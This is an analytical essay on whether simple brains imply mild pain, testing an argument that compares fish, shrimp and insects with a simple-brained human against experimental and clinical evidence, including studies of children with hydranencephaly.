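# Do simple brains mean mild pain? Animals compared with simple-brained humans

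## Pain, simple brains and low estimates

Scientists and philosophers disagree about which animals feel pain, and they know even less about how bad that pain is. Few now doubt that mammals and birds feel pain, but they still disagree about fish, insects, and crustaceans such as crabs and shrimp. People catch, farm and kill these animals in enormous numbers, and mostly assume that the animals do not suffer much. One common reason for this belief is that the animals have simple brains.

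*might intense agony be widespread*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds by comparing these animals with an imagined human who has a comparably simple brain and recoils from injury as they do. It argues that most people would hesitate to say this person feels only mild pain, so they should hesitate to say it of the animals too. The strength of the comparison depends on what "pain", "recoils", "simple" and "mild" mean, since each can mean more than one thing.

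### Pain and the reaction to harm

Nociception is a nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli and its reaction to them. It begins in nociceptors, sensory nerve cells that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue, and it can occur without any feeling. A hand jerks back from a hot stove by reflex, and the insect neurobiologist Meghan Barrett points out that this withdrawal is separable from the pain the brain produces.

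In its 2020 definition, which appears in the review *Pain Perception and Modulation*, the International Association for the Study of Pain calls pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind associated with actual or potential tissue damage. The association adds that activity in sensory neurons alone does not establish that someone is in pain. Pain can also occur without nociception. People who have lost a limb, for example, may feel pain in the missing part. Sentience is the wider capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, including pain.

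Whether a creature feels pain, how intense the pain is (meaning how bad it feels to the creature) and how violently its body reacts are three separate questions. The forum essay treats a violent reaction as presumptive evidence of intense pain. It argues that suffocating fish thrash and lobsters struggle in boiling water much as a person would, so it is reasonably likely that they feel something as bad. A reader objected in the comments that an animal might have a low threshold for thrashing, and so thrash even if its pain is weak. Human patients show that the badness of a pain can vary separately from the rest of it. Schukraft, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients say that they feel a pain but do not find it unpleasant.

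### From reflex to trade-off

"Responding aversively" covers a wide range of behaviour, and the simplest of it is poor evidence of feeling. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) repeats the philosopher Matthias Michel's example of a paramecium, a single cell with no nervous system, which backs away from acid and swims off in another direction. Hardly anyone considers this pain. In animals with nervous systems, the comparable response is the withdrawal reflex, which the biologist Robert Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, defines as a brief reaction that occurs regardless of the animal's other needs.

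Tending or guarding an injury is harder to explain in that way. Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003), in *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, recorded nerve activity in rainbow trout and found receptors on the head that responded to pressure, to temperatures above 40°C and to dilute acetic acid. They then injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of some fish, injected others with harmless saline, and only handled the rest. All the fish breathed faster and stopped eating, but the acid and venom groups did so for longer. Those two groups also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and the acid group rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank wall. In later experiments, morphine and a local anaesthetic each greatly reduced the rocking and rubbing.

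The rubbing matters most here because the fish kept it up for some time and aimed it at the injured spot. Brown crabs similarly attend to the wound after an experimenter removes a claw, and shield it when an intact rival comes near. But the treated trout swam about and used their shelter as usual, and Atlantic cod injected with the same acid did not direct any behaviour at the site. The trout experiment mainly shows that a fish's response to injury can outlast the stimulus.

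An animal can also give up something it needs in order to escape a harmful stimulus. Goldfish, for example, will forgo food to avoid an electric shock. The most informative experiments of this kind use hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one without another to move into. Elwood (2025) reviews them in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*. In one, he and Mirjam Appel housed crabs in the shells of either a preferred or a less preferred snail species and gave shocks inside the shell, raising the voltage every two seconds. Crabs left the less preferred shells at an average of 14.99 volts and the preferred shells at 17.7. In another experiment, only 41 per cent of crabs left their shells when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80 per cent when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95 per cent in plain water.

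A simple reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or on whether a predator might be outside. These crabs were weighing the shock against other things. In a further experiment, crabs shocked 24 hours earlier were still quicker than others to take a new shell. Elwood concludes that the behaviour is consistent with pain but does not prove it, which seems right. Browning and Birch note that some emotional processing in human brains is unconscious, so an animal might in principle weigh harms without feeling them.

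A second limit of trade-off experiments is that they measure how bad a shock is relative to losing a shell, but not how bad either is in absolute terms. Suppose a crab's shock counts for minus ten on some scale of felt value and its shell for plus six, so the crab leaves. If both numbers were divided by a thousand, the crab would still leave. A commenter on the forum essay made the general point that multiplying every reward and punishment by the same positive number, however small, leaves every choice unchanged. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that crabs feel something than evidence of how much they feel.

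The evidence is also uneven across the animals in dispute. Bees, like hermit crabs, make trade-offs, in their case between avoiding heat and getting good food. But a 1984 review cited by Browning and Birch reported that badly injured insects go on feeding and mating as normal. Glass prawns groom an antenna brushed with acetic acid, and groom it less after a local anaesthetic. Other researchers saw no such grooming when they put hydrochloric acid on the antennae of two species of shrimp and one of crayfish. Barrett suspects that the choice of acid may explain the difference, since fruit fly larvae respond to some acids and ignore others. She adds that gaps in the evidence on shrimp often reflect only what scientists have been interested in studying. Most of the roughly 15,000 species of decapod, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimp, have never been used in an experiment on sentience.

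### What makes a brain simple

A brain may be simple because it has few neurons, because it lacks some structure, or because its parts are poorly connected. The animal advocacy group Animal Ethics separates these features in its review *Invertebrate sentience*, and an animal can have one without the others. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, yet its nervous system is highly centralised. The common octopus has about 45 million cells in its central brain but no cortex.

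The structure most often cited is the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which combines much of the brain's information and which many scientists think human pain requires. Fish, crustaceans and insects do not have one. Some sceptics argue from this that they cannot feel pain, on the principle that "structure determines function". *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, a 2025 review of research on crustaceans, points out in reply that octopuses, crabs and humans all see, with very different brains. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that another structure could do the cortex's job, not which one does it in a shrimp. One candidate in trout is the telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain that integrates information and is linked to nociceptors. Decapods have centres called hemiellipsoid bodies that also seem to integrate information. In insects, the candidate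 is the central complex, which resembles the vertebrate midbrain in function, though whether a midbrain is enough for experience is disputed.

Connection is the hardest of the three to measure. Animal Ethics found no agreed method for measuring how centralised a nervous system is. Jellyfish neurons form a loose net, and those of mussels and clams sit in separate clusters around the body. Insects have a true brain, which combines information from several senses and selects an action. Most vertebrate neurons have several branches leaving the cell body, while most invertebrate neurons have one, which may make integrating information less efficient.

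Neuron counts look more exact, although some of the familiar figures are uncertain. The usual human figure is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind it and concluded that nobody can properly justify it, and that the true number may be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. The fish *Danionella translucida* has the smallest known adult vertebrate brain, with about 650,000 neurons. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, a 2019 study, found roughly five million neurons in guppies, almost eight times as many. The zebrafish brain contains about a third more cells than the guppy's, though that count includes cells that are not neurons. These are all very small fish, so their totals are no guide to those of a salmon or a tuna.

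Animal Ethics gives one million neurons for a honeybee and 100,000 for a fruit fly, both round numbers that have been used for years. The FlyWire project's 2024 wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain contains nearly 140,000. The shrimp figure is the weakest. A commenter on the forum essay puts shrimp at a millionth of the human number, which would be 60,000 to 100,000 neurons, but doesn't name a species, and shrimp vary a great deal.

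| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Compared with a human (86 billion) | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 61–99 billion | – | Estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 |
| Guppy | about 5 million | 1 in 17,000 | Counted, in laboratory-bred fish |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | 1 in 86,000 | Old round number |
| *Danionella* | about 650,000 | 1 in 130,000 | Counted |
| Fruit fly | 100,000–140,000 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 860,000 | Upper figure from a full brain map |
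| Shrimp | perhaps 60,000–100,000 | about 1 in a million | Rough ratio, no species given |

These gaps are so large that the uncertainty about humans hardly matters. A honeybee has more neurons than the fish *Danionella*, so anyone who grants pain to all fish and denies it to all insects cannot be relying on neuron number alone. Animals with few neurons can also have many behaviours. Animal Ethics cites a comparison by the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven in which honeybees show 59 distinct behaviours and moose 22, but cautions that the people who compiled the two lists may have divided up behaviour differently.

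### Two low estimates, and how sure of them to be

A low estimate is a judgment that an animal probably feels no pain, or feels pain far weaker than a human's. There are two different ways to argue from an animal's simple brain to a low estimate.

One argument holds that pain requires a certain brain structure, that the animal lacks it, and that the animal therefore feels no pain. Browning and Birch use philosophers' nickname for this argument, "no cortex, no cry". It treats the missing cortex as a defeater, a fact that cancels the support behaviour would otherwise give to the belief that a creature is in pain. If the argument is sound, a trout rubbing its lips is not evidence of pain, however long it does so. But the argument makes no claim about how strong a fish's pain would be, so if something other than a cortex can support pain, it gives no reason to think that the pain is mild.

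The other argument for a low estimate is that the animal may well feel pain, but the pain must be very faint because so few neurons produce it. In the crudest version, intensity is proportional to the number of neurons, so a shrimp's worst pain would be about a millionth as bad as a human's. The trout and hermit crab experiments barely affect this estimate, because they are evidence that the animals feel something, which the estimate already allows for.

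A low probability of pain and a low intensity of pain can produce the same estimate but respond differently to evidence. If someone gives shrimp a one in ten chance of feeling pain, and thinks their pain would be a tenth as intense as a human's, the expected intensity is one hundredth of a human's. Someone who is certain that shrimp feel pain, and that it is a hundredth as intense as a human's, has the same estimate. Proof that shrimp feel pain would raise the first person's estimate tenfold and leave the second person's unchanged.

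An estimate can also be low without being confident. Suppose Anna and Ben both say that a shrimp's pain is probably very faint. Anna is 99.9 per cent sure that it is no more than a hundredth as bad as a human's. Ben thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is about a hundredth as bad, and a 20 per cent chance that it is half as bad. Ben's expected intensity is about 0.11 of the human level, and Anna's is around a tenth of that, unless she thinks the pain could be extreme in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases.

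The human comparison is aimed at people like Anna. The forum essay claims that people would be "hesitant to be confident" that a simple-brained human felt only mild pain, and its author says that the larger thesis, that intense pain is widespread among animals, could be false. Someone can therefore accept the comparison and still think that shrimp probably feel very little. Ben could accept it without changing either of his numbers. Anna would have to lower her 99.9 per cent or find a reason for it other than the simplicity of the shrimp's brain.

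## The comparison with a simple-brained human, premise by premise

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy graduate, posted the forum essay on 30 July 2026 (EA Forum, *Pain and suffering*) under the name of his blog, Bentham's Bulldog (Forethought, *Matthew Adelstein*). He defends what he calls the widespread agony thesis, that fish, crustaceans and insects can all feel intense pain. He calls it plausible rather than very likely, and thinks it deserves far more investigation because so much depends on it. In another post, which Beijer (2026) quotes and attacks in *On insect death and the crisis of post-literacy*, Adelstein gave "over 50% odds" that insects feel pain at all.

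The essay gives eight arguments. Some are about the animals themselves, such as how violently they react and what pain is for in evolution. The human comparison is the seventh, and it is only a few sentences long. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Fish, shrimp and insects have simple brains, and they react aversively to injury.
2. If we met a human with a comparably simple brain who reacted in the same way, we would not be confident that this person felt only mild pain.
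3. Nothing relevant separates this human from the animals.
4. So we should not be confident that the animals feel only mild pain.

Adelstein states the first two steps and the conclusion but not step 3, without which the human case has no bearing on the shrimp. His conclusion is also a little narrower than step 4. He asks for "similar skepticism" towards arguments that animals feel only mild pain, so someone whose low estimate isn't based on animals having simple brains can agree with him and keep the estimate.

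Adelstein says the same kind of comparison answers many objections, and he uses it against another one later in the essay. Some people doubt that simple animals suffer intensely, since the animals cannot reflect on their pain or talk about it. Adelstein replies that babies cannot do so either, and few people think babies can't feel intense pain. That reply is strong because babies are real and almost everyone is sure they can feel intense pain, whereas the reply about simple brains relies on a hypothetical person.

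### Why we would hesitate

Step 2 is a prediction about what people would think. Adelstein supports it by appealing to the reader's own reaction and cites no survey. The prediction is probably right, but people might hesitate for two different reasons. They might take the person's recoil as good evidence of severe pain. Or they might refuse to risk dismissing a person's agony, even if agony is unlikely, because that would be a dreadful mistake. Similarly, a nurse may give morphine to an unresponsive patient who she thinks probably feels nothing, because the morphine does little harm and untreated agony would be terrible.

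Step 4 is about what we may believe, so only hesitation about the evidence supports it. The nurse's kind of caution might also apply to shrimp, but it would then be a reason to treat shrimp more carefully, and someone could accept it while remaining 99 per cent sure that their pain is faint. Adelstein's wording, "hesitant to be confident", suggests that he means hesitation about the evidence. But it is hard to tell which kind of hesitation one is feeling, especially when the subject is a human being.

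### The symmetry principle

Step 3 depends on the symmetry principle, which holds that if a neural fact lowers confidence in pain for an animal, it must lower confidence equally for a human with the same trait, unless further evidence separates the two cases. The principle is hard to reject, because if having few neurons is a reason to expect faint pain, it should be a reason in any creature with few neurons. But the animal and the human may still end up with different probabilities of pain, because they may start with different ones.

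An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that, before learning about either creature's brain, someone thinks the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of a recoiling human being in intense pain, and 1 to 1 for a recoiling shrimp. This person also thinks that a simple brain is ten times as likely in a creature whose pain is mild as in one whose pain is intense. On learning that both creatures have simple brains, the person should divide both odds by ten. The odds become 9.9 to 1 for the human, a probability of about 91 per cent, and 1 to 10 for the shrimp, or about 9 per cent. The person has followed the symmetry principle and still thinks that the human's pain is probably intense and the shrimp's is probably mild.

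So step 3 requires both the symmetry principle and the assumption that the human and the shrimp have roughly the same starting point. A critic can deny that assumption by pointing to other things we know about humans.

The same arithmetic is a bigger problem for Anna, who is 99.9 per cent sure that a shrimp's pain is very faint. If she too began at even odds, and changed them only because the shrimp has a simple brain, she must have divided the odds of intense pain by 999. She then has to divide the odds for the human by 999 as well, which lowers them from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 10. Anna therefore has to be 91 per cent sure that a recoiling human with a simple brain feels only mild pain, which few people would accept.

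Anna can avoid this problem if she already thought intense pain in shrimp very unlikely before she considered their brains, at odds of 1 to 99. Dividing those odds by ten makes her 99.9 per cent sure that shrimp don't feel intense pain, and she can remain 91 per cent confident that the human does. But then most of her confidence about shrimp comes from something other than the simplicity of their brains, and she has to say what it is.

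### From how much a being matters to what it feels

Adelstein calls the comparison a variant of the argument from marginal cases, an older argument in ethics. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, anticipated it. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022), Bentham held that a creature's species, like its skin colour or number of legs, is no reason to abandon it to a tormentor, and that what matters is whether it can suffer. He also said that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant.

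The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the full argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The argument is that whatever trait people offer as a reason to disregard animals, such as weaker reasoning or a lack of language, some humans, for instance babies, also have it. Nobody thinks we may disregard those humans, so the trait cannot justify disregarding animals.

Someone can accept all of this, including that equal suffering counts equally, and still ignore shrimp because they think shrimp hardly suffer. Richard Dawkins wrote in Boing Boing (2011) that most people get Bentham's point but "vaguely think it sort of obvious" that a species' ability to suffer rises with its intellect. This is close to the simplicity inference, that a simple brain means little or no pain.

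Brian Tomasik applies the argument from marginal cases to a related question, whether suffering counts for less in a smaller or simpler brain. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, on his website Reducing Suffering, he notes that men have slightly bigger brains than women on average. He also asks whether people with permanent intellectual disabilities matter less if more complex brains matter more. An opponent could reply, he says, that we have good practical reasons to treat all people as equals, because people have used claims of superiority over other humans to cause immense suffering. Human brains are also similar enough that little is lost by ignoring the differences. This reply makes human equality a wise rule but leaves open whether brain complexity matters in itself. Tomasik remains undecided, and he admits that his essay conflates size and complexity.

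Tomasik's essay also describes a distinction, drawn by the philosopher David DeGrazia, that helps show how Adelstein changed the argument from marginal cases. Suppose someone hits a human and a raccoon. On the view DeGrazia calls unequal consideration, each might suffer five units, and hitting the human might still be worse because humans count for more. On the view he calls unequal interests, every unit of suffering counts the same, but the human might suffer ten units and the raccoon five. People usually use the argument from marginal cases to attack unequal consideration. Adelstein instead challenges unequal interests, and specifically people who are sure that animals suffer very little. This leads to the question Schukraft asks about nonhumans in general, which is what it would take to be justified in believing that they feel pain.

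Our reactions are a less secure guide to how much pain someone feels than to how much they matter. If someone asks whether a disabled person matters less, our refusal can settle the question, because we are deciding how to treat people and no hidden fact could show that we got it wrong. But how bad a pain feels doesn't depend on what we are willing to say about it, and decent people may be unwilling to say true things. This strengthens the opponent's reply in Tomasik's essay, because a rule against ranking humans may be excellent and still be poor evidence about which humans feel more.

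Tomasik would not accept that contrast as it stands. He thinks the amount of suffering in a brain is partly a matter of which features we find morally compelling, so there is no exact number to discover. On his view DeGrazia's two models are not fully distinct, because saying that a human suffers more is partly saying that we care more. If he is right, Anna has been inconsistent in what she cares about rather than wrong about a fact concerning shrimp. That is a less serious criticism, and she could answer it by changing what she cares about. Adelstein's argument is easiest to understand on the ordinary assumption that there is a fact about how much the shrimp's pain hurts.

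### Three consistent responses

The human comparison shows that three beliefs are inconsistent: a simple brain makes us confident that a shrimp's pain is mild, a simple brain would not make us confident that a human's pain is mild, and there is no relevant difference between the shrimp and the human. Anyone who holds all three has to give one up, and can consistently give up any of them.

Adelstein wants us to keep our reaction to the human and raise our estimate of how much pain shrimp feel, or at least hold the low estimate less confidently.

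It is equally consistent to lower the estimate for the human. Someone might say that a person with so simple a brain would probably feel very little, and that we are reluctant to admit it because we sympathize with a human body. People have held similar views about real humans. Adelstein notes that many once thought newborn babies were not conscious, which he and almost everyone else now consider a mistake. That example is a reason to be wary of this response, but it does not show that the response is wrong about every possible human.

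The remaining response is to find a difference between the human and the shrimp that is evidence about whether and how intensely each feels pain. The person's ancestry, the rest of their body, or the way their brain came to be simple might provide such evidence. Being one of us counts only if it makes pain more likely or more intense.

We cannot choose among these by the argument alone. A demand for consistency has even led to the opposite result. *Drawing the Boundaries of Animal Sentience* (Veit and Huebner 2026) describes a 1646 letter in which René Descartes considered whether all, some, or no animals are sentient. He found it incredible that oysters and sponges could be sentient, as they would have to be if all animals were. He also thought that any line between sentient and insentient animals would be arbitrary, so he denied sentience to all of them. Descartes and Adelstein both demand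 that we treat like cases alike, but they start from different cases. Descartes was surer about oysters than about dogs, so he applied his judgment about oysters to dogs, while Adelstein expects us to be surer about the human than about the shrimp and to apply our judgment about the human to the shrimp.

Descartes accepted the use of language with understanding as evidence of sentience. Adelstein's imagined human, who has a shrimp's brain, would presumably have no language, so Descartes would also have had to deny that this human feels, or find some other evidence of feeling.

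It is reasonable to give up whichever belief has the least support. Our reaction to the simple-brained human has little, because it is a guess about a case no one has experienced. But confidence that a simple brain means faint pain has no more, because it would need a theory of how brains produce feeling. In Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness*, a philosopher who works on insect welfare writes that we could dismiss the evidence for insect pain if a consensus theory ruled such pain out. Studying the science left him less confident in any theory that does. *Arthropod non sentience*, a reply to an earlier post of Adelstein's, nevertheless declares the consciousness of arthropods, the group that includes insects and shrimp, "too small to measure", and concludes that no effort on their behalf is worthwhile, however cheap. The human comparison is a good reason to ask what supports that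 degree of certainty.

Being less certain that the pain is mild does not give us a reason to think it intense. Elsewhere in his essay, Adelstein says that if we know very little about some aliens, we should not confidently declare that they are very small. That is right, but we should not declare that they are large either. Someone who gives up 99.9 per cent confidence that the pain is mild might settle at 95 per cent or at 50, and the human comparison gives no reason to choose one over the other. A higher estimate of the pain's intensity has to come from evidence about the animals, such as the hermit crabs' willingness to leave a good shell.

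### Which simple-brained human?

Adelstein says only that the human has a "comparatively simple brain". One reader asked in the comments whether the argument applies at most to mammals, presumably because a human brain is still a mammal's brain however much of it is missing. The answer depends on whether we imagine a person with very few neurons, no cortex or an insect's wiring.

**A brain as small as a shrimp's.** Suppose the person has about 100,000 neurons instead of 86 billion. Such a person is logically possible but could not live, because a human body with so few neurons could hardly see, swallow or stand. Tomasik quotes the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, who explain that large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons, and that bigger brains also add sensory precision, detail, parallel processing and storage.

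This matters because when we try to picture the person, we picture somebody who winces, cries out and looks at us, which takes far more than 100,000 neurons. If we picture only what a shrimp does, perhaps flicking away and rubbing the injured part, we react much less strongly, and some people may not react at all.

We also have better intuitions about small reductions in brain size than about huge ones. Tomasik imagines a mad scientist who moves half of your brain into a dead body and helps both halves rewire themselves until there are two people who can live and act in the world. He suspects that most people would think the two deserve more moral concern than the one, though perhaps not exactly twice as much. It is also natural to think that each would feel a burn about as badly as you did before the split. But getting from 86 billion neurons to 100,000 takes about twenty halvings, and nobody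 can reliably imagine being the person at the end, however confident they are about the first halving.

Another of Tomasik's examples still gives some reason to hesitate. Harry the Human is exercising to music when his knee sends 500 pain signals, which then drop to 50. Because he is also receiving 500 signals of enjoyment, he barely notices the 50 and carries on. Sam the Snail is moving towards something he likes, with five signals of enjoyment, when a shock produces the same 50 pain signals. They overwhelm his enjoyment, and he recoils at once. If pain is relative in this way, a tiny-brained human might be in agony from very little neural activity.

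But Tomasik also takes this thought to an extreme with the example of a branch predictor, a small circuit in a computer chip that guesses which instruction will come next. A wrong guess is about the worst thing that can happen to the circuit by the standard of its task, yet hardly anyone thinks it is a catastrophe for the circuit. So the size of a signal relative to the rest of the system cannot be all that matters, and reasonable people will still disagree about the tiny-brained human.

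**A brain without a cortex.** We know such a human is possible because some children are born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most or all of the cerebral cortex is missing. This case also draws the strongest reaction, since few people who saw such a child cry after an injury would feel sure that the pain was mild or absent. Whether that reaction is right depends on facts about the real children.

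Evidence from humans without a cortex can more easily undermine than support the claim that animals without one cannot feel pain. If even one such human feels pain, then a cortex is not necessary for pain, and its absence in fish does not show that they feel none. Even if these humans feel nothing, a fish might still feel pain, because some other structure in its brain could do the cortex's job.

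The example of a human without a cortex is a much weaker objection to the claim that shrimp feel pain too faintly to matter. Such a person can still have billions of neurons, tens of thousands of times as many as a shrimp, with most of them in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Someone who thinks the intensity of pain depends on the number of neurons can therefore say that the person suffers badly and the shrimp does not.

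**A brain wired like an insect's.** Now suppose the person's skull contains a brain wired like a fruit fly's, connected somehow to human eyes and muscles. This brain has few neurons, no cortex and an insect's pattern of connections, so it is the only one of the three that matches an animal in every respect. It is also the hardest to think of as a human brain, because every part that might produce feeling is a fly's.

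Someone who thinks flies feel almost nothing will probably say the same of this person and describe the case as a fly operating a human body, while someone who thinks flies may suffer terribly will worry about the person too. Because both base their judgment of the human on their judgment of the fly, the imagined human cannot help settle what flies feel.

The more the imagined brain resembles the animal's, the better the symmetry principle applies, but the less we learn from our reaction to the human beyond what we already believed about the animal. A brain closer to an ordinary human's provokes a stronger reaction, but also makes it easier for a critic to say that the two cases differ. The cortexless human is the best of the three cases because it isolates a single fact about the brain and because real people are in that condition. The other two are much further from cases we know how to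 judge.

We can test our reaction by replacing the human with an alien. In his argument from behaviour, Adelstein imagines aliens that struggle and thrash when boiled, and says it would be reasonable to give decent odds that they feel intense pain. Suppose these aliens have brains like a fly's. If we are as hesitant to call their pain mild as we are with the insect-wired human, then we are reacting to the thrashing, and the human comparison adds nothing to the argument from behaviour. If we are more hesitant with the human, then something about being human is affecting our judgment, and that could be real evidence of pain or only sympathy.

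## Humans who lack the cortex or other brain regions tied to pain

Children with hydranencephaly are the closest real cases to the imagined human without a cortex. The condition can result from a stroke in the womb. The body then absorbs the dead tissue, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, usually survives.

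Adelstein predicts that we would hesitate to say that such a person feels only mild pain, but some doctors have not hesitated. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007) reports that medical staff are fairly often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure. In 1994 a medical task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, in which a patient is awake but shows no sign of awareness. Parents, however, are almost unanimous that their children feel pain. So the second step of the human comparison holds for parents but not for some of the professionals who treat these children. Adelstein could reply that the professionals should have hesitated, but whether he would be right depends on how good the evidence is that the children feel pain.

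### What the children do when something hurts

In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues published examinations of four children with hydranencephaly, whom they had seen at home, and judged all four to be conscious. According to *When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026), the signs they recorded included musical preferences, responses to pain, and telling familiar people from strangers. Merker says that the children met the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination, which are behavioural. We trust those criteria in adults partly because adults who meet them can usually tell us that they are conscious, which children with hydranencephaly cannot do.

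Merker also read more than 26,000 messages in an internet group for the families, and in October 2004 he spent a week with five of the children, aged ten months to five years, and their parents. The children smiled and laughed, and showed displeasure by fussing, arching their backs and crying. Some made a noise by kicking trinkets hung in a frame, and seemed pleased with the result.

*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) surveyed 108 carers. Of the 92 who answered the question "Does your child feel pain?", 96 per cent said yes, the most one-sided answer in the survey. When asked how the child showed it, 70 of 85 carers mentioned crying, from whimpers to screams, and a few mentioned stiffening, grimacing or flinching. But only 9 per cent of 90 carers had ever seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt.

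Rubbing and guarding a wound are among the better signs of pain in animals, and by that standard the evidence is better for the acid-injected trout than for the children. The children's disabilities probably explain the difference. Most have severe movement problems like those of cerebral palsy, many see poorly, and 74 per cent of carers said that the child did not reach for objects. If a child cannot move her hand to a sore knee, her not rubbing it is almost no evidence about whether it hurts. But without such behaviour, the case for pain in these children rests mainly on their crying.

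The survey has other weaknesses. The carers were volunteers from an online support group and a website that together reached about 200 families. Parents of a responsive child may be more likely to join and reply. Twenty-nine of the children had died before the survey, so their carers answered from memory. All the carers had strong reasons to believe that their child had an inner life. Aleman had founded the support group, and while the survey was still open, Merker published his theory that consciousness does not need a cortex.

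Aleman and Merker use the survey's own results to answer the objection that parents are biased. Parents inclined to exaggerate could easily have claimed to have seen their child touch a sore spot at least once, but 91 per cent said they never had. Most also said their child did not give hugs or kisses. This is good evidence that the carers accurately reported what they saw, but they still had to infer pain from behaviour such as crying.

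Some people with hydranencephaly are much less responsive. Aleman and Merker mention a woman living in an institution whose condition closely resembled a vegetative state. They suspect that children need affection and stimulation to develop responses at all, and the title of Shewmon's paper calls the vegetative diagnosis a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It is equally possible that the woman had lost more of her brain than the children in the survey.

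### Spared cortex and reflexes

In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) do not accept that these children show feeling without a cortex. Their first objection is that the children usually have some cortex left. Merker himself writes that cortex may survive at the back of the brain, on the underside of the temporal lobes, and in a strip along the midline that can extend into the frontal lobe. Brains damaged early in life also reorganise, so the remaining cortex might do more than its size suggests.

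Merker replies that the remnants of cortex are often scarred or cut off from the rest of the brain. He also argues that the surviving tissue doesn't match the senses that work. Part of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex hardly ever does, so if the remnants were responsible for sight and hearing, the children should see better than they hear. But 93 per cent of carers said that their child could hear, and only 31 per cent gave an unqualified yes about sight. The state of the lower brain explains this pattern better, because the brainstem's hearing pathway is intact while the optic nerve is often damaged.

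This argument is convincing for hearing, but it leaves open where the children's pain would come from. The midline strip that sometimes survives is close to the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions most active in brain scans of people in pain. Better evidence against a role for the remnants comes from a girl whom the neurologist Gamper described in 1926. She had no brain tissue above the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, and even her thalamus did not work. Merker cites her because she smiled as other humans do. Her smile shows that the brainstem can produce an expression of feeling, but not that she felt anything.

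Key and colleagues also object that Merker did not analyse scans of the five children's brains or test their senses quantitatively. The survey has the same gap, and Aleman and Merker acknowledge that they did not know how much of the brain each child had lost. Until someone compares scans with careful tests, nobody can say whether the children with the least cortex cry as readily as those with more.

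The last objection is that the reactions may be reflexes. Similar reactions occur in animals whose upper brain has been disconnected, in children who lack the midbrain as well as the cortex, and in healthy adults under ether. This is a strong reason not to rely on a single cry or flinch. The objection is weaker against the rest of the children's behaviour, because a reflex would not normally depend on who was in the room. Of the carers, 88 per cent said the child recognised certain voices, and 89 per cent said one person could comfort the child better than another.

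Merker gives particular weight to absence seizures, brief lapses in which a person stares blankly and stops responding. Sixty per cent of carers said their child had such lapses, and most of those carers found it easy to tell when the child was "back". He and Aleman argue that the child must be returning to consciousness. A critic could say that the child is starting to respond again, with or without any feeling.

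It is more likely than not that at least some of these children feel pain, and the main evidence is their varied and selective behaviour. Key and colleagues show that pain in these children is unproven, but they do not say outright that the children feel nothing.

### Patients who can describe their pain

Patients who have lost less of the brain can tell us what they feel. Merker describes 750 epilepsy operations that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper had reported on by 1954. The patients had only local anaesthetic, so they stayed awake and talked while the surgeons removed large areas of cortex. None of these removals interrupted the patient's consciousness. But every patient kept a great deal of cortex, so the operations show only that no single one of these areas is essential for consciousness.

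Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) report a more direct test in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. They examined a 55-year-old man called Roger, who had a viral infection at 28 that destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. Scans of people in pain reliably show activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate, and many researchers had concluded that these regions, with others such as the amygdala, produce the unpleasantness of pain. If they were right, Roger should have felt little or no unpleasantness from pain.

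The researchers put his hand in circulating water at 0°C, behind a curtain and without telling him what temperature to expect. They did this on four days, each time after putting the same hand in water at 33°C as a control. On some trials he rated how strong the pain was, and on others how unpleasant it was. His rating in the cold water reached the maximum of 10 on three trials and 8.7 on the fourth, but it stayed near zero in the warm water. He took his hand out of the cold water after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He shouted much more than people usually do in this test.

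So a person can suffer from pain without the regions that scans most often link to suffering. Roger's pain was, if anything, worse than normal. This may be because the comparison men were younger, 29 on average, or because he was less inhibited about complaining. But Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the lost regions help to regulate pain, and that Roger could not regulate his without them. If they are right, losing some pain-related regions can make pain worse, so a brain with fewer of them does not necessarily produce milder pain.

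Pain asymbolia, in which patients feel pain without being distressed by it, suggests that the insula and neighbouring cortex contribute to that distress. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, usually after damage to these regions. Feinstein and colleagues reply that the best-known group, six stroke patients, had damage on only one side of the brain, that the damage often spread beyond the insula, and that researchers tested them soon after their strokes. Roger had lived with his injury for 27 years, and his brain may have reorganised in that time.

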